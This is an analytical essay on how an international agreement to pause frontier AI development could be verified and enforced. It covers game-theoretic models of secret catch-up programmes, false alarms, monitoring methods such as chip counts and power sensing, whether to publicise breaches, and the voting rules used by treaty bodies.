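The response window is the time a secret follower needs to catch up with the paused leader. It starts at 12 months, twice the follower's six-month lag. In the model, the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has fewer of these to absorb as the gap closes. By month 24 the follower has so many more chips that it would need only 5.74 months, although neither side has built a better AI model.

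| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A shorter window requires more monitoring, and the two sides will accept it only while the pause is worth more than the 1.0 they would get from racing. The pause is no longer worth that much once the window falls below 6.89 months, at month 18.9. Gan calls this the agreement's clock. Negotiators who looked only at the gap between the two countries' models would miss this change, because that gap hasn't changed.

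A fixed deadline for finding breaches would also fail. Suppose a treaty required inspectors to detect any secret programme within a year, and they found one after ten months. They would have met the deadline, but a programme that started in month 12 would have overtaken the leader more than a month before they found it. Gan suggests deadlines that get shorter over time, or an earlier planned restart.

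How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on the price of monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, after which the planned restart would come before a secret programme could catch up. If it costs twice as much, the two sides never sign. Slow responses also shorten the agreement. Cooperation ends at month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after a finding, and at month 10.9 if it needs two.

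An agreement can also last longer if it is worth more. Suppose the follower promises to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors check that it does. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during the pause by about a third. Cheating is then less tempting, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

Cheating is harder to deter between near-equal rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At the original price of monitoring, the two would never reach an agreement, though at half that price they could. If the rivals start level, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a country needs a 12-month lead to dominate, but never begins if a six-month lead is enough. Plan A may face this problem because its pause is meant to last five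 years and the plan deliberately lets others catch up with the leaders.

The direction of these results is more reliable than the dates. Gan calls the calibration illustrative and takes several inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments about a scenario. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, although in its own simulation a leader that restarted on schedule would still reach the final stage of development first. But if chips accumulate during a pause, a secret programme will have more of them later, whatever the exact numbers. A treaty that limited the growth of each side's chip stock would directly delay those dates.

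In one of Gan's variations, a race is so dangerous that the threat of retaliation is not believable at first. A race carries a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in the main example, but an 80 per cent chance when Gan simulates the scenario behind the calibration. At that level of risk, a leader that discovered a breach would rather wait than join the race, so its threat to restart would deter nobody. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race easier to survive, and cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Governments that believe the gravest warnings about AI would therefore need some other way to respond to a breach.

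### False alarms

Gan assumes that every finding is true. Real inspectors and intelligence agencies would sometimes accuse a government that had complied, and retaliation would then destroy an agreement nobody had broken.

Suppose that 5 per cent of governments under review are cheating, and that monitors raise an alarm about 80 per cent of those that cheat and 10 per cent of those that comply. In 1,000 reviews, monitors would catch 40 of the 50 cheats, but they would also raise false alarms about 95 of the 950 governments that complied. Since only 40 of the 135 alarms would be right, there would be about a 30 per cent chance that a government facing an alarm was cheating.

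A second, independent source would also flag 32 of the 40 cheats but fewer than 10 of the 95 innocent governments, so a second alarm would raise the probability of cheating to 77 per cent. The table shows what happens when a government acts only after a given number of alarms.

| Independent alarms required | Probability that the accused is cheating | Chance of acting against a cheat | Chance of acting against a government that complied |
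|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 77% | 64% | 1% |
| 3 | 96% | 51% | 0.1% |

If one alarm were enough to restart development, the agreement would more likely than not collapse by the seventh review, even if the government under review had always complied.

With Gan's payoffs, a government does better to wait than to restart unless the probability that its rival is cheating is above about 79 per cent. If it restarts, both sides race and it gets 1.0. If it waits, it gets 2.5 if its rival is innocent and 0.6 if its rival is cheating. One alarm leaves the probability far below 79 per cent, two leave it just below, and three raise it above. If the government waited for three alarms, a cheat would still have a 51 per cent chance of being caught, well above the 32 per cent needed to deter it. But all three would have to arrive within the response window, and in Gan's model even a two-month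 delay shortens the agreement by eight months.

The alarms must also be independent. A fault in the cooling system might cause two power meters on the same cable to give the same false sign of a secret training run, so the second reading would add no evidence. A power reading and an employee's testimony are much less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

Inspections can resolve some suspicions of cheating. In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant inside a mountain at Kumchang-ni. North Korea let an American team visit in May 1999, after Washington promised food aid, and the team found largely empty tunnels. The agreement that had frozen North Korea's plutonium programme survived for another three years.

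*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a series of steps for responding to such ambiguous evidence. The accuser would first ask for an explanation, then carry out a focused investigation, and then demand more intrusive checks at the site. If doubts remained, it could ask for a temporary shutdown of the suspect computers or impose a partial penalty. A shutdown would be especially useful in an AI dispute because it would stop any secret programme from advancing during the investigation, leaving more time to respond. The accused would also find it easier to accept than a full restart by its rival.

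### Inspections that reveal too much

Governments often refuse inspections that could show they are complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may also help their own government attack that state or build weapons that exploit its weaknesses. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is high enough to reveal cheating and low enough to be safe for the inspected state.

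In their model, if inspections revealed only compliance, two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the victim would respond, because the inspected state could open up until cheating was almost certain to be discovered. Fear of cheating therefore can't explain failed negotiations unless openness is also dangerous.

Coe and Vaynman find this danger in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq had hidden programmes before, so they took the lack of direct evidence in 2002 as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. That inference helped bring about the 2003 invasion. Iraq's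 obstruction had produced something like a false alarm, which only full access could have corrected, and Iraq feared full access most.

States have found it easier to limit weapons they can count from outside. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have exposed its weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept limits on Germany without inspections. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count during construction. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited arms that each could monitor on its own. They agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where both thought inspections would reveal little else, as with the INF Treaty.

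On this account, an AI agreement would be easiest to reach if it limited the number of chips and hardest if it limited how people used them. Counting chips is like monitoring uranium plants, which are large, few and hard to disguise. Checking each training run means inspecting facilities that also hold model weights, trade secrets and perhaps military projects. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish declaring ownership of chips from declaring their use. They accept that a rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The threat of sabotage makes such a list more dangerous, and a state that expected an attack on its data centres would be reluctant to disclose them.

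Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman consider trivial compared with the cost of arms or war. We can combine the two models by including the harm that inspection does to each side's security. If that harm were equivalent to 0.5, an invented figure, whether or not anyone cheats, the most that either side would pay for monitoring would fall from 1.5 to 1.0. The agreement would need a response window of at least 10.3 months, and cooperation would last a little under six months instead of almost nineteen.

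Domestic politics may change how much openness rivals will accept. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, uncertainty caused by domestic events such as a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. But one side might find an agreement signed then less attractive once the uncertainty has passed.

### Whether to publicise a breach

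A government that discovers a breach must decide whom to tell. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2014) questions the common assumption that exposing a breach strengthens the rule by shaming the offender and warning others. It cites research on crime and drug use in which people who learn that others are breaking a rule sometimes become more likely to break it themselves.

*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) describes two ways publicity can weaken international rules. Publicity raises the number of breaches that governments know about, so compliance looks less normal. It also makes the offender seem more threatening, which gives its neighbours a reason to arm. In Granovetter's model, news of one more defection could bring down an agreement that had survived the first. Coe and Vaynman mention another drawback, that evidence of cheating may show the cheat how it was caught.

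Governments do sometimes keep quiet for these reasons. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, suggested that the minimum American aim might be to keep Israel's possession of nuclear weapons from becoming an established international fact. Israel had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was not violating it. But an announcement would have put pressure on Arab governments to seek their own nuclear weapons, and on Moscow to help them.

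One argument for publicizing violations is that staying silent can harm the government that does so. An occasional paper from NIPP (2026), the think tank that published Dodge and Hochberg's article, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiations, and that it then keeps observing an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. The paper concludes that this "may prolong an agreement and process" but damages the integrity of both and can harm American security. Silence can also lead to the kind of erosion that Panke and Petersohn describe if other members learn of the breach anyway.

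Publicity has worked when an accuser had strong evidence and a plan. In January 1984, President Reagan publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the ABM Treaty with its Krasnoyarsk radar. The treaty survived, and Moscow eventually gave up the radar. In September 2009, the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant near the city of Qom. Their intelligence agencies had followed the project for years, and the governments had waited until they were confident of the evidence. Two months later, China and Russia voted with them at the International Atomic Energy Agency to call on Iran to stop construction, and the Security Council tightened sanctions the following June. Publicity united the accusers but did not stop the programme, and Iran began enriching uranium at the plant about two years after the announcement.

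Publicizing a breach of an AI agreement could lead other members to imitate it or make them feel threatened, and the second danger deserves more weight. News of a secret training run would suggest that someone might be close to a decisive lead, and governments that fear such a lead may break an agreement on modest suspicion. But smaller members can't help enforce a rule if they don't know that anyone has broken it. A reasonable compromise would be to tell the members confidentially first, give the accused a short time to explain, and announce a confirmed breach together with the response to it. Members would then be less likely to conclude that everyone was cheating or that nobody cared.

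### What inspectors could check in December 2026

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of large-scale AI into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work is what its operator claims, that it obeys the rules, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A cheat will look for the task that inspectors do worst. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a breach in each of the first three tasks but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a cheat would build a hidden data centre. The real detection rate would then be 20 per cent, below the 32 per cent required in Gan's model.

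Baker and colleagues identify six sources of evidence that could together cover these tasks, in a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been peer reviewed. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. They expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people are available sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. All six are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and smaller projects could escape notice.

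Counting chips is the simplest check, at least inside a building that inspectors may enter. No rival states have yet counted each other's AI chips, and smuggling and foreign rentals show how hard it would be to find chips elsewhere. In *Part III* of a report on hardware for AI agreements, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose tracking chips from the factory onwards, using a register of factories, chips and data centres. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of about one device in 1,000. If a government had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but the chance would be only about 10 per cent if it had tampered with 100. Sampling could therefore help to expose a large secret training project, but it would rarely stop someone from tampering with a single device to steal a model.

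When a company trains a model across many chips, the chips usually work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed that a power meter outside the chips could detect such training even when an operator had hidden it within a declared workload of answering users' requests. The test caught most long, disguised training runs within a day. According to the paper, an operator could also weaken the detector, so the test is promising but not yet dependable enough for inspections.

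A month later, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examined the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 during training, everyday model use and work unrelated to AI. Some of the training was hidden among declared requests. The researchers controlled the laboratory equipment, but under a treaty the inspected state would control the building and might interfere with the sensors. Baker and colleagues therefore list tamper-proof enclosures among the things engineers still have to build.

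*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a schematic design for a gateway that would capture all the data entering and leaving a group of AI computers, so that inspectors could later check it against the operator's declaration. The design doesn't address whether the declared work is allowed, and it can't detect an undeclared data centre.

Training records are already open to some outsiders in both China and the United States. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. But they have no rule giving independent evaluators continuing access while a company develops a model. Anthropic has voluntarily given METR's staff such access, but American law doesn't require it.

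None of this lets Washington read Chinese records or Beijing read American ones, and each would suspect the other's regulator of protecting domestic companies. Inspectors could check a record by repeating a sample of the training steps and comparing the results. They would need computers that both sides trusted and better ways to spot records designed to pass the test, and Baker and colleagues list both as unsolved problems.

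*Hardware guarantees* would build monitoring into the chips themselves. Some advanced chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets outsiders run an agreed test on secret data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. If it were secure enough, it would reduce Coe and Vaynman's problem, because inspectors could learn that a model complied without learning anything else about it. But Baker and colleagues expect attackers could defeat the current versions.

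Aarne and Petrie propose a stronger version, in which each AI chip would carry a separate "guarantee processor" that could prove what the chip had done and block forbidden work. Rival states would have to trust the design, and they have reason to be suspicious, since people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. One solution would be to give each device two guarantee processors, one made by each bloc, and have the device lock itself if their outputs differed. Nobody has built such a system to a standard that both the United States and China would accept.

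| Method | What people can do now | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip counts** | Count the chips at a site that inspectors may enter | A register complete enough to expose hidden stocks |
| **Data-centre inspection** | Detect some hidden training from power use in tests | Sensors that work inside a rival's data centre despite tampering |
| **Training records** | Examine records under national law or by a company's invitation | Reruns that convince a foreign government without exposing the model |
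| **Hardware guarantees** | Run limited confidential tests on some chips | Chips that rivals trust to report or block a breach |
| **Whistleblowers, interviews and spying** | Begin with little new technology | Evidence that they would find a breach quickly enough |

Hidden data centres are the weakest point in monitoring, because power meters and gateways work only at sites that inspectors know about. For now, governments would have to find the others mainly through spies, satellite images and people willing to talk. Those methods can be slow, as the Soviet germ weapons programme showed. Iraq hid most of its own programme for four years after the Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Members of an AI agreement with a 12-month response window could not wait for similar luck, so a well-protected whistleblower programme should be among the first things they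 set up.

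## How voting rules decide whether a breach is named and answered

Under many treaties, a council of member governments decides what evidence of a breach proves and what to do about it, so a whistleblower's evidence of a hidden data centre would not by itself oblige anyone to act. Some governments on the council will be allies of the accused, and the number of votes required for a decision can then matter as much as the quality of the evidence.

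### Four decisions on a board of 15

A council may have to decide whether to open an inspection, whether a breach has occurred, whether to authorise a penalty, and when to end it. Each decision can have its own voting rule. Drafters have good reason to make inspections easier to start than penalties, because a mistaken penalty can wreck the agreement, while a mistaken inspection wastes some money and reveals some secrets.

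In a hypothetical case, a board of 15 governments must decide whether a country broke a cap on AI training. Nine members are convinced it did, but the other six shield the country because they are its allies or depend on its chips. A year later, six members bring a false charge against another country, and the other nine oppose the charge. The table shows the outcome of each case under four voting rules. The last rule is a form of *reverse voting*, under which a finding or sanction takes effect unless a set majority votes to stop it.

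| Rule | Votes required | True charge (nine for, six against) | False charge (six for, nine against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple majority** | 8 in favour | Passes | Fails |
| **Two-thirds** | 10 in favour | Fails | Fails |
| **Consensus** | None against | Fails | Fails |
| **Reverse two-thirds** | 10 against to stop it | Stands | Stands |

A simple majority gets both cases right only because most members are honest in both. The accused would have escaped under this rule too if eight governments had shielded it.

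No voting rule prevents both false findings and blocked true ones. If a finding needs *k* supporters on this board, *k* dishonest members can push through a false one and 16 − *k* can block a true one. Under a two-thirds rule, ten dishonest members could convict an innocent country and six could protect a guilty one. The reverse rule swaps these numbers. Since they always add up to 16, any change that makes false findings harder to push through makes true ones easier to block. Drafters have to choose which mistake to guard against more. Blocking a true finding is worse if a single breach could be decisive, and a false finding is worse if it would restart the race, especially since many alarms are false.

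The table assumes that everyone votes. Governments often prefer silence to accusing a powerful state, as they did over the mercenary contracts. Suppose five of the nine members convinced of the breach abstain, leaving four votes for the finding and six against. The guilty country then escapes if the finding needs eight votes to pass, but is convicted if eight votes are needed to block it. With full turnout, the two rules always give the same result, so the advantage of this kind of reverse voting is that timid members can help the accuser by abstaining.

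Voting rules also affect how long a penalty lasts. The UN Security Council's 1990 sanctions on Iraq had no expiry date, so lifting them took a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto. Most of the sanctions lasted until 2003. If a penalty lapses unless members renew it, the accused's allies have the advantage, because they only have to block renewal.

### When outvoted members obey

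A vote settles a dispute only if the losers accept it. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) worked out which voting rule governments should choose when nobody can force them to obey the result. In their model, governments vote repeatedly on joint actions, such as changing a common tariff, that work only if every member takes part. Each action benefits its supporters and harms its opponents, and governments choose the voting rule before they know which side they will be on in future votes.

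If a court could enforce the results of a vote, some form of majority rule would usually be best, because the supporters' gains can outweigh the opponents' losses. Without a court, an outvoted government has to decide whether it is better off obeying. If it disobeys, cooperation ends for good.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Three governments vote by simple majority. A supporter gains 5 from an action, an opponent loses 6, and each government is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal. All three support a proposal one time in eight, for a total gain of 15. Exactly two support it three times in eight, for a total gain of 4 (5 + 5 − 6). The average is 3.375 per vote, or 1.125 for each government. An outvoted government therefore obeys if

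6 ≤ 1.125 × δ/(1 − δ),

where δ is again the discount factor. This requires a δ of at least 0.84. If the governments care less about the future than that, majority rule won't survive its first divisive vote. They would do better to require unanimity, which is worth only 0.625 per vote to each of them but never asks anyone to act against its own interest.

Requiring a larger majority would not make outvoted governments more willing to comply, because a government gains as much by disobeying after losing fourteen to one as after losing eight to seven. In the model, the best workable rule is therefore either the majority that would be ideal if a court enforced decisions or full unanimity, never a threshold in between.

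Majority rule is easier to sustain when governments are stable or vote often, because both make future cooperation more valuable. It is also easier when members think alike, because they gain more from cooperating and so have more to lose by disobeying. Such members could also live with unanimity most easily. If the three governments in the example all agreed on 60 per cent of proposals instead of 25 per cent, the required discount factor would fall from 0.84 to 0.77. Paying the outvoted members also helps, unless governments care very little about the future.

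Maggi and Morelli also show why one organisation might use two voting rules. Opponents lose more from a sensitive decision than from a technical one, so they are more tempted to disobey it. For a middle range of discount factors, the best arrangement is unanimity on sensitive matters and majority voting on technical ones. The European Union (EU) does roughly this, requiring unanimity on foreign policy and on admitting new members.

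For an AI agreement, the model fits best where a decision binds every member, such as a vote to lower the cap on training runs. If the United States lost such a vote, it could ignore the new cap, and the others would have little reason to follow it. The model fits penalties less well, because members can impose sanctions without the offender's help. It also assumes that all members begin alike, but the United States and China would know from the start that they were the most likely to be accused, and would judge any voting rule with that in mind.

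### Opening an inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. According to *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, the convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 governments, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention.

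Yet no state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. The United States, Britain and France had a clear opportunity in April 2018, after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, but a week later they bombed three Syrian sites instead. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection. The voting rule would hardly have stopped them, since only 24 states in the entire membership sided with Syria in a vote on a related question that June.

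Governments seem to have had other reasons for not requesting inspections. A search that found nothing might appear to clear a guilty state, and the accused state could demand inspections in return. A rule that makes inspections easy to open does little to deter cheating if no government is willing to use it.

In negotiations over the nuclear test-ban treaty, the United States wanted an inspection to go ahead unless the treaty's council voted to stop it, while China wanted every inspection to need the council's approval. The 1996 compromise requires 30 of the council's 51 members to approve a request within 96 hours, so 22 members can block an inspection just by abstaining.

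The voting rule changes once inspectors are in the country. They report within 25 days, and their work then continues unless a majority of the council votes to end it. This protects the country from inspections that few others support, and stops its allies from quietly ending an inspection that is close to finding evidence of a breach.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the full conference of members decides on penalties. It must first seek consensus. If that fails, its president must put off the vote for 24 hours and try again to reach consensus, after which a two-thirds majority can decide, according to the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the organisation set up to prepare for the treaty. The treaty has never entered into force, so no government has tested these rules.

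### The votes on Syria

In November 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end the work of the joint team that had blamed the Syrian government for the Khan Shaykhun attack. The inspectorate could still establish that someone had used chemical weapons, but not who.

In June 2018 Britain and its allies took the question to the convention's full membership, where no member has a veto. Members voted 82 to 24 to let the inspectorate name those responsible, well above the required two-thirds of votes cast. After that, they did not need to vote on each attack. In April 2020 the inspectorate's new team concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017.

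The penalty took another year. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and to sit on the council. They had never before punished a member in this way. The motion passed because the convention does not count abstentions, which gave it 85 per cent of the votes. If abstentions had counted against it, its share would have been 64 per cent, four votes short of the required two-thirds.

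Through these votes, members named Syria as an offender after Russia had protected it for years, but they did not make it comply. Bashar al-Assad's government had still not given a full account of its chemical weapons when rebels overthrew it in December 2024. For an AI agreement, the 2018 decision is the more useful precedent, because members voted once on who should judge violations and then left the judgments to investigators. Members of an AI agreement would probably find such a vote easier before anyone had been accused.

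### Reverse voting in trade, sanctions and budgets

Before 1995, a country that lost a dispute under world trade rules could block the ruling, because adopting it required consensus. The World Trade Organization (WTO) then introduced reverse consensus, under which a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The same rule applies to requests for permission to retaliate, so in practice no country can block a ruling or a retaliation request.

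But the WTO kept ordinary consensus for appointing the seven judges of its Appellate Body. The United States complained that these judges were exceeding their powers, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. In December 2019 the number of judges fell below the three needed to hear a case. Since then, a government that loses a dispute has been able to file an appeal that cannot be heard, and the ruling does not become binding while the appeal is pending. Reverse consensus had removed the veto over rulings, but the United States could still veto appointments. If an AI treaty protected findings in the same way but left the choice of inspectors to ordinary consensus, a government could likewise block every inspector's appointment.

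Iran's 2015 nuclear deal had a stronger form of reverse voting. Any other party to the deal could complain to the UN Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. Old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council passed a resolution to keep them suspended. Britain, France or the United States could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by voting.

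On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany complained to the UN Security Council that Iran was breaching the nuclear deal. Iran had long been enriching uranium far beyond the deal's limits, though it had started only after the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. On 19 September, four of the council's 15 members voted to keep the UN sanctions suspended, and nine voted against. Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which also got four votes. Both resolutions fell well short of the nine votes they required, so nobody needed to veto them, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Under ordinary rules, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions.

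Iran, Russia and China declared the return of the sanctions invalid, and Russia and China refused to enforce them. The voting rule had produced a formal answer to the breach but could not make the losers cooperate, which is the central difficulty in Maggi and Morelli's model. Similarly, when the United States tried to restore the sanctions itself in 2020, 13 of the council's 15 members replied that it had given up that right by leaving the deal, and they continued to treat the sanctions as lifted. Under reverse voting, a few members can impose a result that the rest refuse to recognise.

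The EU asks its members to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. In November 2003 the European Commission, which enforces this limit, proposed moving France and Germany a step closer to fines. The proposals needed a qualified majority of finance ministers. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's, and the proposals failed.

In 2011 the EU switched to reverse voting for fines on countries that use the euro, so a fine the Commission proposes now takes effect unless a special majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. In July 2016 the ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had done too little to cut their deficits. The Commission then proposed fines of zero, and the ministers let this stand. When the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, was asked that year why France had been given leeway, he answered, "because it is France".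 By 2025 no country had paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

The new rule made it harder for ministers to protect one another, but the Commission now had to initiate any confrontation with a member government, and it was no more eager to do so than the ministers had been. An AI inspectorate with the same power over the United States or China would probably be even more reluctant, since it would rely on both for money and access.

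### Whether votes destroy a habit of consensus

Diplomats often avoid votes because they fear that outvoted governments will stop cooperating. Events at the chemical weapons body give this fear some support. The body had long taken most decisions by consensus, but in November 2016 its council passed a decision on Syria by 28 votes to 4, with nine abstentions. It needed 28 votes to pass. The two larger votes followed in 2018 and 2021. Disagreement also spread to other business. In November 2018 Russia and others opposed a budget that would pay for the new investigators, and members passed it by 99 to 27. The conferences that review the convention every five years ended without an agreed text in 2018 and 2023.

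But the order of events suggests that the votes mostly resulted from the split. Russia had already ended the earlier investigation with its veto, and members turned to voting because they could no longer agree on an answer by consensus. Members still reached consensus on some difficult subjects. In November 2019, less than two years after a Russian nerve agent poisoned a former spy in Salisbury, England, members including Russia agreed without a vote to add the agent's chemical family to the convention's strictest list. Neither Russia nor Syria left the convention.

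WTO members, by contrast, kept their custom of deciding by consensus, and as a result the Appellate Body can no longer hear appeals. About 130 members have repeatedly proposed filling its empty seats, and the United States has blocked the proposal more than 80 times. Some trade lawyers suggested appointing judges by majority vote, but the members did not try it.

Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, could decide any matter by vote, but its members took most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). A government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to compromise before the vote. However, Intelsat's members were disagreeing about satellites and contracts rather than whether one of them had cheated.

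On this evidence, votes did some damage to consensus on matters close to the original dispute but little elsewhere. But refusing to vote left the offender or the objector in control. Voting is riskier when the same members lose every time, because governments that see a procedure as unfair may turn against the norm it is meant to uphold.

### Voting in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues would put their treaty under an Executive Council that at first has only two members, the United States and China. The council can act only if both agree, and either can veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. Inspecting a suspected site requires the council's consensus, so the United States could block a Chinese request to inspect an American data centre. The draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule. Under that convention,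 an inspection goes ahead unless the accused government can gather 31 votes to stop it.

The council would also decide whether anyone had violated the treaty. After finding a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions. The draft does not bar an accused member from voting, so either power could block a finding against itself and could probably protect its allies too.

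A government can respond without the council's permission. If it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, it may take "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes. These must be necessary and proportionate and, outside emergencies, a last resort. The government must also publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but because it acts by consensus, the attacking government could veto any criticism.

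Oddly, the draft therefore lets either power block an inspection of its own territory, but neither could use the council to stop the other from bombing a data centre. Scher and colleagues hope to avoid hasty attacks by giving an accused government only 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. They want members to wait for a ruling before acting, but a government has little reason to wait for a ruling that the accused can block.

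In the meantime, the two powers would still check on each other independently, and both would receive everything the technical body learned. A blocked inspection would itself be a warning, but the other power would have to guess whether its rival was hiding a breach or a military secret.

Consensus works much better in another part of the draft, which requires both American and Chinese inspectors at the site to give written approval for the mid-sized training runs that need it. If they disagree, the run does not start, whereas a suspicious data centre keeps running when the two powers disagree about an inspection. Drafters could correct this by requiring a suspected site to shut down until both sides were satisfied. Each power might then raise false doubts to stop its rival's work, so the treaty would have to limit such demands. The draft already limits inspections to 20 a year in any one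 country, and a similar limit could apply to shutdowns.

The council may admit more members, but if each one gets a veto, every addition makes a blocked finding more likely. In a version of Maggi and Morelli's model where an organisation can admit new members, the best rule may start as unanimity and later switch to a majority, but never the reverse. This suggests that the council could begin with consensus and set a date for reconsidering it, though the two founders would have to agree to give up their vetoes.

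### Weighted votes modelled on Intelsat

An AI body could also give some members more votes than others. Intelsat's votes depended on how much each country used the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent, and its share could not fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed American support plus another 12.5 per cent, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. On some subjects, including budgets and launches, the additional share required fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that much, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent.

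Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to a joint project led by democracies. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would agree not to carry out very large training runs elsewhere without permission. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the eight other founding members would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

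Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States could make them alone. Enforcing the rules would be a "major decision" that needs two-thirds. The other countries would have at most 48 per cent, so they could never enforce the rules against the United States without its consent. To enforce them against anyone else, the United States would need about another 15 per cent, and the other founders would have barely enough votes to supply it.

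This check on American power might still fail, because companies could buy shares in the project but would get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could take major decisions alone. The main proposal prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty in its appendix omits that condition.

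Forethought's proposal would also give smaller members ways to answer an American breach that they could not outvote. The project's data centres would have kill switches that leaders of all the founding countries could use. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could unlock it without two-thirds of them. But half the data centres would be in the United States, where the government might disable the switches before breaking the agreement.

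Intelsat's most useful feature for judging breaches may be that its voting threshold fell with time. An AI council could require ten of 15 votes to find a breach in the first week and eight after that, which would give the accused time to explain without letting its allies protect it indefinitely. Intelsat's 60-day wait would be far too long if the council had only a few months to respond.

### An agreement between two powers

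In an agreement with only two members, a finding can require either one vote or both. If it requires consensus, the accused can block it. Under reverse consensus, a finding stands unless both members reject it, so the accuser wins unless it votes against its own charge. Neither the United States nor China would have much reason to accept a procedure in which its rival's vote was enough to convict it.

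The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow avoided the problem by having no outside body rule on breaches. Each side drew its own conclusions and argued them in joint commissions, as the two did for six years over the Krasnoyarsk radar. This can work when there is time to argue, but it leaves the two sides without an agreed finding, so allies and neutral countries have to decide for themselves whom to believe.

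Adding neutral judges would create a majority. In 1981, after the hostage crisis in Tehran, Iran and the United States set up a tribunal to settle financial claims. Each appointed three of its nine judges, and the other three came from neutral countries. If the two sides could not agree on the neutral judges, an outside authority chose them, so neither government could block their appointment, as the United States later did with judges on the WTO's appeals court. The tribunal decided thousands of claims even though the two countries had no diplomatic relations. But those claims were about money, and losing a case would not have threatened either government's security.

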